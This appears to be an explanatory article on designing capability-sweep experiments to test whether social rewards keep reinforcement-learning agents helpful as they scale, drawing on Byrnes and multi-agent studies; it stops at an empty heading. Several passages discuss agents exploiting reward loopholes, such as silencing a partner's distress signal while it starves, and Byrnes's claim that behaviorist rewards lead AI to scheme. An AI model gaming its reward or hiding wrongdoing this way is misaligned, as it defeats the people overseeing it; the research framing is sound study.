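# Capability-sweep experiments for predicting how social drives behave in more capable agents

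## What is a capability sweep of a social reward, and why run one?

A capability sweep is a set of training runs that use the same reward function, the code that scores each moment of an agent's experience, but vary how capable the agent can become. In a sweep of a social reward, the score depends partly on how another agent is doing, or on what that other agent thinks of the one being trained. Researchers run a sweep to see how the reward shapes behaviour in weak agents, which are cheap to train and harmless, and to judge from them what the same reward would produce in an agent too capable to test safely.

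### A small agent that shares food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a computer version of an experiment in which capuchin monkeys, separated by a mesh, chose to share food. Their simplest world has two agents, each with an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. One agent, the Possessor, controls all the food. It can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food to the other agent, the Partner, which restores the Partner's energy. The Partner can do nothing. An episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

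Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor 20 times under each of four conditions. When its reward depended only on its own energy, the Possessor rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. Letting it also see the Partner's energy level did not improve the results. Passing became common only when the Possessor's reward included the Partner's need. With that reward but no view of the Partner's energy, the Possessor passed food often and indiscriminately. With both, it passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

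The social part of the Possessor's reward makes it help. But because of how reinforcement learning works, the food-sharing result doesn't show whether it would still help if it had the same reward but a far larger network, planned thousands of steps ahead and trained for the equivalent of many lifetimes.

### Reward, policy, value and planning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a score and adjusts itself so as to score better. Programmers write the reward function. They do not write the behaviour, which sits in a *policy*: the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

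$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Yoshida and Man set it at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Their reward function rests on a "drive" $D$, a number that rises as an agent's body departs from its healthy state. The agent earns reward by bringing the drive down:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

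The constant $\beta$ only scales the reward, while the weight $w$ sets how much the Partner's hunger counts. At $w = 0$ it doesn't count at all; Yoshida and Man used $w = 0.5$ in the conditions that produced helping. An agent's drive is about 3.0 at low energy and about 0.05 at high energy. If the Partner's drive takes the same form as the Possessor's, then with $\beta = 1$ the Possessor receives a reward of about 2.9 for relieving its own hunger and about 1.5 for relieving the Partner's. A *social-reward specification* is an exact statement, like this one, of how another agent's state, actions or opinion enters the reward function.

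Most learning agents also train a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. It lets the agent treat a situation as good or bad before the reward arrives. In the food-sharing agent, one small recurrent network feeds both the policy and the value function.

That agent does not plan; its policy maps each observation to an action. An agent that plans also has a model of its world. It simulates several courses of action, uses the value function to judge where each would lead, and then acts. The number of steps it simulates is its *planning depth*.

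The reward function is a small, fixed part of the system, while training produces the policy, the value function and the world model. Two agents with identical reward code can end up with different policies because one can learn things that the other cannot. A capability sweep measures how much behaviour changes as capability varies under the same reward code.

### Where a social reward would come from

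Steven Byrnes works on the safety of *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that uses the brain's learning methods. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), a summary of revisions to his online series, he describes the human brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning (learning with a world model and planning) that researchers have not yet invented. He thinks it is an "actor-critic" form, in which a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) learn side by side.

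Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch, starting life with no useful content, much as a neural network starts with random weights. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds specific evolved reactions and supplies the reward, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. On this view, every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, traces back directly or indirectly to the Steering Subsystem.

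Byrnes draws one of his arguments from AI. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward function always returned zero, Byrnes points out, it would emit random moves forever and never take up a cause. A learner of this type therefore needs a reward from somewhere. He also cites rodent studies that found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting and sociality. Whether the cortex is the same type of learner as MuZero is disputed. Byrnes himself lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, a copy of the brain's reward function would leave out part of what makes people social.

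Byrnes distinguishes *Sympathy Reward*, which comes from believing that someone you like is happy, from *Approval Reward*, which comes from believing that someone you like thinks well of you. The food-sharing reward is a crude relative of Sympathy Reward. It doesn't depend on whether the Possessor likes the Partner, and in the basic experiment it doesn't depend on belief either, because the simulator gives the reward function the Partner's true energy level. A later experiment by Yoshida and Man is closer to Sympathy Reward. The Partner shows an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that depends on its hidden energy, and the Possessor learns to read such expressions by practising on its own. The reward then depends on the energy level that the Possessor infers. Approval Reward has no counterpart in these experiments, since the Partner has no opinion of anyone.

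In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes proposes a research programme to work out what the innate circuits behind these instincts compute, and how they lead, after a lifetime of learning, to social and moral thought. In machine learning terms, the open problem is to work out the brain's exact reward function.

### Why scale is the problem

If that programme succeeds, developers could follow what Byrnes calls the "social-instinct AGI" path, which he describes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (first published in 2022, revised in January 2026). They would copy the human social drives, remove undesirable ones such as schadenfreude, and use the rest as the AGI's reward function. They would not choose the AGI's particular goals, so their confidence in it would rest on the drives that produced those goals.

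The easy argument for trusting such a system is that the AGI lies within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. Byrnes thinks this argument will almost certainly fail. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and its copy of the human drives is unlikely to be complete. It could also have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether more intelligence would systematically change its motives. Clever people can have good or bad character, and even if intelligence and morality were firmly related among humans, he would be quite hesitant to extend that relationship far outside the normal human range.

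That leaves the hard argument, which requires understanding how drives and experience combine to produce motives. A capability sweep would supply a modest piece of it by showing what happens to the combination as the learner becomes more capable. A sweep is a series of sandbox tests, meaning trials in a closed environment. Byrnes hopes such tests will provide additional evidence but doubts they would suffice on their own.

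Greater capability could make an agent more or less helpful. One version of the food-sharing agent infers the Partner's energy from its expression. Yoshida and Man compared agents that had trained this inference with agents whose inference stayed random, in a slightly larger world where the Possessor must carry the food along a row of five positions. When the agent both observed the inferred energy and was rewarded based on it, the pair survived for about 2,800 steps on average with trained inference and about 1,200 without, so the more competent agent was the better helper in this case.

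But the reward depends on the expression, which is only a sign of hunger. In that small world, the Possessor can change the expression only by feeding the Partner. An agent with more options might find another way, and it would then collect the social reward while the Partner starved. Byrnes argues more generally that no principled line separates a clever solution the programmer hadn't thought of from the exploitation of a loophole in the specification. A search strong enough to find such solutions will also find loopholes. Both effects are plausible, and both could occur in the same agent at different levels of capability, so we can't determine the direction of the trend by argument alone.

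### An early suggestion, and the aintelope project

An early suggestion to test this by experiment came from a sceptical commenter on an online post about aligning AI through the brain's prosocial algorithms. The commenter expected the research to yield toy models whose prosocial behaviour would be too simple for hard moral dilemmas, and worried in particular about differences in power. Kindness between humans seems to depend on rough equality, and human treatment of animals other than pets shows what can happen without it. The commenter proposed designing training runs that include agents with very different amounts of compute, to see how stable the prosocial behaviour is and how the instincts' parameters need tuning to keep it stable.

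This differs a little from a sweep, which raises an agent's capability from one run to the next. The commenter had in mind a capability gap between agents that live together. If the partner stays the same throughout, as the helpless Partner in the food-sharing world would, every increase in the Possessor's capability also widens the gap. To learn whether the gap or the agent's own capability mattered, an experimenter would have to add runs in which the partner becomes more capable too.

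In 2022, three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg began some of the groundwork with a project called aintelope, which took up Byrnes's call to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Within weeks they had a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. They wanted to show that a few simple instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, that instincts shorten training, and eventually that a handful of them can produce prosocial behaviour in a group. They did not plan to vary capability.

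The team's *Aintelope project update*, from early 2024, reports that volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research, began six months of support for two members. The update describes hackathons, a registered company, work on agents with several instincts and a policy on hazardous information, but it does not report any prosocial behaviour.

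The code led to a paper, *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024), which presents small grid worlds for testing agents. Aintelope's founders were among the contributors to the code. In one world, two agents share a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and an agent gains a cooperation score whenever the other eats. A later version of the paper gives results for three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three types of network, after about a million training steps. When the layout changed between episodes, all nine combinations scored between about −82 and −90. An agent that moved at random scored −87, and one that followed hand-written rules scored 41.5.

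Those scores are weak evidence about social motives, because the agents seem to have lacked the skill to act on any they had. The same algorithms also failed to keep a single agent properly fed. When the layout never changed, the best DQN agent's score on the sharing task rose to −5.5. If the smallest agents in a sweep perform at chance, the sweep would show more helping as capability grows, but much of that rise could come from skill at finding food. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored 11 on the changing layouts in a single trial, but it differs from the other agents in algorithm, training data and size, so the comparison cannot isolate an effect of scale.

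Aintelope still exists but has a different main project. The Foresight Institute now supports its co-founder, Gunnar Zarncke, for work that the institute's 2026 profile of him calls "Unsupervised Agent Discovery". *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) describes the method, which searches unlabelled data for groups of variables that behave like an agent with a boundary around it. No test of the original aim, to get prosocial behaviour from a few simple instincts, appears to have been published.

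### Three axes and two uses

"Capability" has to become something that an experimenter can set. A sweep uses three quantities:

- **Network size** is the number of adjustable connections in the networks that hold the policy, the value function and any world model. It is the nearest equivalent of Byrnes's extra neurons.
- **Planning depth** is how many steps ahead the agent simulates before it chooses an action. A deeper planner can find routes to reward that pay off late.
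- **Training length** is how much experience the agent has had, usually in steps taken in its world.

The experimenter also needs a *behaviour measure*, a single number to track, such as the share of episodes in which the agent helps its partner. With the social reward fixed, the sweep estimates a function

$$b = f(N, d, T)$$

where $b$ is the behaviour measure, $N$ the network size, $d$ the planning depth and $T$ the training length. Each point needs several runs from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Pihlakas saw DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, the benchmark paper reports, and a single run per setting would usually miss a failure of that kind. The runs add up quickly. Five network sizes, four planning depths and 20 seeds make 400 runs, and a matching set with the social weight at zero makes 800, before anyone varies the training length.

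A sweep can test whether behaviour depends on scale at all. The experimenter compares agents within the tested range and checks whether $f$ is flat, rises or falls along each axis. Finding a clear fall in helping would be useful even if nobody could say where the fall ends, because it would be evidence against installing that reward in any larger agent.

The more ambitious use of a sweep is to predict how more capable agents will behave. The experimenter fits a curve to the smaller agents, extends it, and checks it against a *held-out scale*, one larger than any used in the fit. Only a curve that passes this check can credibly be extended to agents that nobody has built. Prediction requires much stronger evidence, because many curves that agree over the tested range diverge beyond it, and because behaviour may depart from the trend altogether.

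No published study appears to have taken one social reward across all three axes. Yoshida and Man's experiments look at first like a start. They used the same kind of social coupling in three worlds, with larger networks and longer training each time:

| World | Units in hidden layer | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Food sharing, no movement | 16 | 25,000 |
| Row of five positions | 32 | 1,000,000 |
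| Open field, both agents mobile | 64 | 20,000,000 |

Helping appeared in all three worlds. In the open field, where an accident can leave an agent unable to move, Yoshida and Man recorded one agent fetching food and carrying it back to revive the other. The series shows that a coupled reward can produce helping in more than one setting, with a network suited to each. But no agent planned, and because network size, training length and the difficulty of the world all rose together, we can't attribute a change in behaviour to any one of them. A sweep would train the 16-unit agent, the 64-unit agent and much larger ones in one of these worlds, keeping the reward and everything else in it fixed.

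Such runs would be direct evidence. Studies that vary one axis for agents in a social dilemma are nearly as direct, if the reward stays fixed and has a social part. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. Trends in agents with purely selfish rewards, or in systems that play games or predict text, are analogies. They can help with fitting a curve and show how curves fail, but they don't show what a reward for another's wellbeing does in a larger mind.

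## How can the social reward stay the same while the agent changes?

A capability sweep compares agents that share a reward function, so its results mean little if the reward changes along with the agent. Copying the reward code between runs may or may not prevent this, depending on where the code gets its information about the other agent. The source may be the simulator's record of that agent's payoffs, a signal that agent gives off, or the learning agent's own beliefs.

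### Reward from the partner's true payoffs

Most experiments use the simulator's record. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave to one or both agents in a pair:

$$U = (1-w)\,R_{\text{own}} + w\,R_{\text{partner}}$$

At $w = 0$ the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both payoffs equally, and at 1 it ignores its own.

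In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which pays well only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. Suppose hunting together pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone loses 2. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. At $w = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 37.5%, because leaving the partner to hunt alone now looks worse, and hunting alone looks less bad since the partner still gets 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's weight makes joint hunting easier to reach. In training, one prosocial agent in a pair did almost as well as two. Coordination was harder in larger groups, and in a five-player game where the project's success depends on the smallest effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

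In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by foraging while the partner hunts, so it is not quite a social dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests a weighted sum in two social dilemmas. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, and a patch that they strip bare never regrows. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The experiment began with agents trained to be selfish and lowered $s$ in stages. The group's average reward was 295 at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, where another agent's apple is worth about two fifths as much to an agent as its own. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, the threshold was slightly lower, between 0.25 and 0.29. Because the reward responds so sharply to the weight, anything that alters the effective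 weight as agents become more capable could be mistaken for an effect of capability in a sweep.

Inequity aversion is a different formula, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For agent $i$ in a group of $n$:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{k_{\text{envy}}}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{k_{\text{guilt}}}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

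The agent loses reward when others earn more than it does (envy) and when it earns more than they do (guilt). Because agents rarely earn at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

In the inequity aversion experiments, groups of five agents trained on Cleanup and Harvest, earlier versions of the same two games, in which an agent can also spend 1 point to fine another 50. Selfish agents did badly in both. In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five to clean steadily, while envy did not help. In Harvest, a single envious agent could stop the others from overpicking by fining them, but the fines wasted a lot of reward. Inequity aversion is a poorer model of sympathy than the weighted sum, even where it produces cooperation, because an envious agent can increase its own reward by making others worse off.

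Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined concern for others with a preference for equality:

$$U = \left((1-w)\,R_{\text{own}}^{\,\rho} + w\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the weighted sum, and lower values of $\rho$ favour equal shares. With $w = 0.5$, payoffs of 9 and 1 have a value of 5 when $\rho = 1$, the same as payoffs of 5 and 5. When $\rho = 0.5$, the value of 9 and 1 falls to 4, while that of 5 and 5 stays at 5. In both games, agents with the combined formula earned more in total and shared it more equally than selfish or inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues' analysis suggests that the altruistic part led agents to contribute and the fairness part made the contributions mutual.

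These formulas use only quantities from the simulator, none from the agent's network. If a 16-unit agent and a million-unit agent cause the same events, they receive the same reward. The same code therefore defines the same reward function at every scale, although more capable agents will cause different events.

### Reward from a visible signal

A designer could instead subtract a point for every step in which the agent hears its partner cry. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem contains similarly crude detectors, which respond to faces, voices or the movement of a spider. Such detectors make mistakes. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of newly hatched geese, which normally follow their mother but will follow a boot or a box if they see one at the critical age.

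A fixed detector doesn't depend on the agent's network, so the same code defines the same reward for every agent, provided they all have the same sensors. But a cry, like the Partner's emotional expression, is only a sign of need, and a capable agent might avoid hearing it by moving away or muffling the partner. The experimenter should record the partner's true condition as well as the signal, and plot both against capability. If the crying stops while the partner goes hungry, the agent has found a loophole that smaller agents missed.

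### Reward from the agent's own beliefs

If Byrnes is right, human social drives belong here. He writes in *Social drives 1* that Sympathy Reward depends on how a friend seems to be doing, which may differ from how the friend is actually doing.

It is hard to explain how evolution could build such a reward. Genes can specify a circuit in the brainstem, but not which neurons will come to represent "Rita thinks I'm stupid", because the cortex learns that concept during life. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. His proposed solution begins with a *short-term predictor*, a small learning system that takes the cortex's activity as input and learns to predict an innate reaction. After enough painful experiences, a predictor for cringing responds to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates a partly overlapping set of neurons,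 so it produces a weaker cringe signal. An innate circuit can use that signal as evidence of what someone else feels, and issue reward accordingly. Byrnes is confident about the predictors but considers his specific accounts of social instincts speculative.

On this account, the reward's input is learned. How strongly the second thought triggers the predictor depends on how the cortex has learned to represent self and other. A larger network might represent the two more distinctly, which would weaken the signal, or it might recognise suffering that a smaller one would miss. Two agents with the same innate code could therefore receive different rewards for the same event.

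Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents offer a small, concrete case. In the version where the Possessor infers hunger from the Partner's expression, a learned decoder supplies the energy level that enters the reward. In the five-position world, the drive is the square of the energy's distance from zero, a meal raises energy by 0.1, the reward scale is 100 and the social weight is 0.5. If the Partner's energy is −0.6, a meal should earn the Possessor a social reward of

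$$100 \times 0.5 \times (0.6^2 - 0.5^2) = 5.5$$

leaving aside the little energy that each step uses. Now suppose that a poorly trained decoder outputs only a third of the true deficit. The same meal earns about 0.6, a ninth as much, from the same line of code. This complicates the finding that pairs survived longer when the Possessor had trained its decoder. In that comparison the decoder fed the reward as well as the agent's observations, so training it changed the agent's incentives along with its perception.

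If a decoder's input is public, like the expressions in Yoshida and Man's work, an experimenter could train one decoder, freeze it and give it to every agent. A predictor that reads an agent's internal concepts couldn't be shared this way, because those concepts differ from network to network. Only the innate circuit and the rule that trains the predictor could then stay fixed. To measure how far the reward has drifted, the experimenter can still put every trained agent through the same test situations and compare the reward it receives with the reward that the partner's true state would have produced. If helping and reward fall together, the predictor is a likely cause.

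The difficulty matters because Byrnes also argues, in *Reward Function Design*, that reward functions he calls "behaviorist" will eventually produce AI that schemes. A behaviorist reward function depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as payoff-based and signal-based rewards do. His reason is that under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. If he is right, nobody should install in an AGI the rewards that are easiest to hold constant in a sweep.

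### What else changes with capability

Even with a payoff-based reward, other things can change as agents grow, including how well the training settings suit the network. Two of these settings are the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network, and the batch size, which is the amount of experience behind each adjustment. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tried 49 combinations of the two at each of seven computing budgets, in two single-player games. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the best batch size by about 2.5 in one game and 1.8 in the other, while the best learning rate barely changed. If an experimenter tunes these settings only for small agents, large agents may help less simply because they have learned badly.

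With five seeds for each of the 49 combinations, full retuning takes 245 runs for one network size at one budget. Zheng and colleagues instead fitted a trend to the best settings at small budgets and used it to predict settings for a budget ten times larger. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game and 63.5 in the other, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings in the grid. They did not study agents that plan, so there is no such rule for the planning axis.

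The experimenter must also decide what to tune for. Choosing the settings that produce the most helping would bias the result, because helping is what the sweep measures. Willis and colleagues tuned on a single-player version of each game, where the best settings are those that earn the most reward, and a sweep can do the same.

The discount factor limits how much a deep planner can gain from its depth. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one, so a rescue that takes that long is almost worthless to the agent. At 0.999, which Zheng and colleagues used, it counts for 37%. Every agent in the sweep should have the same discount factor, high enough for the deepest planner. For inequity aversion, Hughes and colleagues also used the discount factor to set how fast the running totals fade, so changing it would change the social reward too. Setting the fade rate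 with a separate constant in the reward code avoids this.

Skill can also change how large the social term is relative to the material one. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee et al., 2020) expresses the split of reward between an agent and its group as an angle, and bases the social term on the gap between that angle and a target. If every agent collects twice as many apples, the material reward doubles but the angle and the social term stay the same, so concern for others counts for less as the group becomes more skilled.

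The weighted sum avoids this because both of its parts double. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in simple matrix-style games, increasing all payoffs by the same factor does not change the share of reward players can keep while still cooperating. The experimenter should hold $w$ fixed and record the material and social parts of the reward separately at every scale. If the training software rescales rewards, it should rescale the total, because rescaling each part separately would change $w$.

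The partner's ability may rise as well. Yoshida and Man trained both agents in their open-field world with one shared network, so any improvement in the helper also improved the agent it helped. A larger agent in such a world might help less because its partner needs less help. The partner also affects whether an agent benefits from being kind. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that an agent does better to play selfishly if its partner cannot adapt enough, and Hughes and colleagues found that guilt helped groups solve Cleanup only when most members had it.

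Experimenters can keep the social reward the same by training every agent with the same panel of partners, which range from weak to strong and no longer learn. They then test each agent with a few partners it hasn't met, in case it has only learned the quirks of the ones it trained with. Runs in which partners train together are still worth doing, but they address the separate question of what happens when everyone becomes more capable at once.

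Some tasks are too easy to separate strong agents. In the food-sharing world an episode stops after 2,000 steps, so once a small agent reliably keeps both animals alive that long, a larger one cannot score higher. A pilot with the smallest and largest agents would reveal this. If their scores match, the experimenter needs a harder task. Wei and colleagues made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning action fail half the time. Commons Harvest can be made harder by adding agents, since groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard going, while groups of five to seven destroyed it. All the agents should face every level of difficulty, because giving the harder versions only to the larger agents would mix the effect of the task with the effect of capability.

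### The zero-weight control

A *zero-weight control* is a matching run in which the experimenter multiplies the social part of the reward by zero. The quantity of interest is then the difference

$$\Delta(N,d,T) = f_{w}(N,d,T) - f_{0}(N,d,T)$$

where $f_w$ is the behaviour measure with the social reward and $f_0$ is the measure without it, for network size $N$, planning depth $d$ and training length $T$.

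One of Willis and colleagues' games shows why the control is necessary. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points shared among all five agents. Eating either colour makes more of that colour grow, so although eating green looks like a sacrifice, a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green and benefiting when the others do too. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red. Agents learned to eat green only when they began alone and gained companions gradually. In a sweep, larger selfish agents might learn to eat green without this help. Apparent kindness would then rise with capability, and without the control an experimenter would attribute the rise to the social reward.

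The control agent must match the social agent in everything except the social reward. Yoshida and Man's "none" condition removes both the social reward and the agent's view of its partner's energy. Their "cognitive" condition keeps the view and removes only the reward, so it is the better control for an agent that has both. With the weighted sum, the experimenter should delete only the $w R_{\text{partner}}$ term and keep the factor $(1-w)$ on the agent's own reward. Raising the factor to 1 would not change which policy is best, but it would change the size of the rewards and perhaps how fast the agent learns.

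### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may fail to help because it has little motive, because it doesn't know that its partner is in trouble, or because it lacks the skill. In Byrnes's human example, an observer learns almost nothing about Alice's sympathy from her failure to help Bob if she is in another country or doesn't know that he is suffering. A behaviour measure should therefore count only occasions when the partner needs help and the agent could provide it. Yoshida and Man's total of food passed would be a poor measure, since an agent can score well by passing food constantly. Their count of how often the Possessor passed food while the Partner was low on energy is closer to what is needed.

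When helping is very easy, whether an agent helps depends much less on its skill. Hughes and colleagues made helping easy in small two-player games where an agent can press a button to send apples to a player in another room. Selfish agents almost never pressed it. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Every agent in a sweep could take a test like this after training.

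Research on language models offers another method, which is to automate one side of an exchange at a time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) does this with models that must exchange pieces of information to finish their tasks. When the system sent every necessary request automatically, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini still completed fewer than 20% of the optimal number of tasks, so the failure lay in their responses. When the system fulfilled every request automatically, GPT-4.1-mini completed less than 30%, which points to a lack of competence. Behaviour alone can mislead, since an observer might well take a broken promise for bad faith, but *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, attributes the broken promises it found to a gap in capability. The models in these studies had no fixed social reward, so the studies help with designing a sweep but provide little evidence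 about its likely result.

For a harder task, the experimenter can estimate ability directly by training another agent of the same size whose reward consists only of the partner's welfare. Willis and colleagues used a similar yardstick when they took the score of agents with a fully shared reward to represent full cooperation. Dividing the helping rate by this estimate gives a rough measure of willingness. The figures below are invented:

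| Agent | Helps under the social reward | Helps when only the partner's welfare counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Large | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |

The large agent helps twice as much as the small one but uses a smaller share of its ability to help. The estimate of that ability can be too low, because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions mattered. In both of Willis and colleagues' social dilemmas, agents scored best when they kept somewhat more of their own reward.

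When the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the experimenter should track the share of emergencies the agent notices as a second behaviour measure. Byrnes points out that Sympathy Reward makes another's suffering unpleasant to notice, which gives people a motive to look away. If the experimenter discarded every episode in which the agent didn't notice its partner's hunger, an agent that had learned to look away would appear perfectly kind.

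### An example grid

Suppose that a sweep covers six network sizes, four planning depths and four training lengths, with ten seeds for each combination. That makes 960 runs, and the zero-weight controls double it:

$$6 \times 4 \times 4 \times 10 \times 2 = 1{,}920$$

Tuning runs and ability checks are additional. Ten seeds can miss rare failures. If a type of agent fails badly in 5% of runs, as Pihlakas saw with DQN, there is only a 40% chance of seeing a failure in ten seeds.

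One option is to train each agent once, for the longest period, and save copies of it, or *checkpoints*, at the three shorter lengths. This cuts the number of runs to 480, but computation falls by a smaller proportion. If the four lengths are 1, 3, 10 and 30 million steps, separate runs take 44 million steps per combination and seed, while a single run with checkpoints takes 30 million, about a third less.

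A checkpoint also differs from a finished short run. Zheng and colleagues, like many others, lowered the learning rate steadily to zero so that the network settles by the end of training. An agent saved a third of the way through a long run still has two thirds of its initial learning rate and has not settled, whereas a separate run of that length would have finished at zero. If unsettled agents behave more erratically, the schedule will cause part of the improvement in helping that seems to come from longer training.

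One way around this is to keep the learning rate constant during the main run, copy the agent at each checkpoint, and train each copy briefly while its learning rate falls to zero. Another is to train separate short runs for a few combinations and check whether they match the checkpoints. In either case, measurements from one run share a seed and their errors tend to be correlated, so the four training lengths are not four independent results.

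The largest networks use most of the computation. If each network is four times the size of the one below it and computation grows in proportion to size, the largest accounts for about three quarters of the total. It is also the natural choice to hold out for testing the prediction, so the test would take about three times as much computation as gathering the data behind the prediction.

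## What happens to behaviour when only the network grows?

No published study appears to have trained agents on one social reward across a range of network sizes. Of the two closest experiments, one studied social dilemmas but compared just two sizes of selfish agent. The other trained networks of widely varying size, but on rewards that left out or underweighted part of what their designers wanted. Neither is direct evidence about a reward for another's wellbeing, but both give reasons to doubt that a larger network simply does more of what a smaller one did.

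### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two grid-world games. Each agent used a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the future reward of every available action, and usually picked the action with the highest estimate. By default, the network had two hidden layers of 32 units each.

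In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a new apple appears some time after a player takes the old one. Each player can also fire a beam, and hitting the other player twice removes them from the game for a while. This earns no points, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful.

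In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within the radius. A wolf can hunt alone, join its partner before the chase, or find the prey and wait for its partner. The experiment measured selfish behaviour by the rate of lone captures.

The two games have similar payoffs. Leibo and colleagues took policies that had learned to cooperate and policies that had learned to defect, played them against each other and averaged the rewards. They found that both games contain a prisoner's dilemma.

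Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and found opposite effects in the two games. Agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they made fewer lone captures. Two other changes to the agents each affected behaviour the same way in both games. Agents that discounted the future less defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

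Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. To shoot a rival in Gathering, an agent must track and target a moving player, whereas it can pick apples while mostly ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, the selfish behaviour is easier to learn, since a lone hunter can ignore its partner while a pair must coordinate. Extra capacity favours the more complex behaviour, whether it is cooperative or selfish.

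The explanation is plausible, but two games offer only a limited test of it. Two network sizes are also too few to show the shape of the curve, because the same results could fit a steady trend, a sudden jump, or a rise that later reverses.

If the explanation is right, the direction of a size trend depends on the task as well as the reward. In Yoshida and Man's five-position world, carrying food to the Partner takes more skill than eating it, so larger networks should help the Partner more. If the same world contained a loophole that took still more skill to find, helping might rise with size and then fall. An experimenter could check for this in advance by training networks of each size twice, once on a reward for helping alone and once on a reward for exploiting the loophole alone. The smallest network that learns each behaviour roughly indicates the size at which that behaviour could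 appear.

A social reward would not necessarily reverse the trend in Gathering. With the weighted sum, an apple is worth $1-w$ to the agent that eats it, and $w$ if its partner eats it. Suppose apples are so scarce that one player could collect them all. An agent that removes its partner then gets the partner's apples, and gains on each one

$$(1-w) - w = 1 - 2w$$

The gain from shooting is 1 for a selfish agent, 0.6 at $w = 0.2$, and zero at $w = 0.5$. An agent that cares somewhat less about its partner than about itself would therefore still gain from shooting, and a larger network might learn to do it. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

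A zero-weight control at every size could also reveal effects that would otherwise be missed, because selfish agents' behaviour changes with size too. If agents with a social reward were equally peaceful at every size in Gathering, scale would seem to have no effect on them, even though the reward was preventing more aggression in larger networks.

Network size can affect how much results vary as well as their average. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares networks of 64 and 128 nodes in populations whose agents can punish one another. Confidence intervals for cooperation were much wider with 64 nodes, so the study used 128 for its experiments. A capability sweep has to include the noisy sizes, so it needs more seeds for them.

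### Larger networks and flawed rewards

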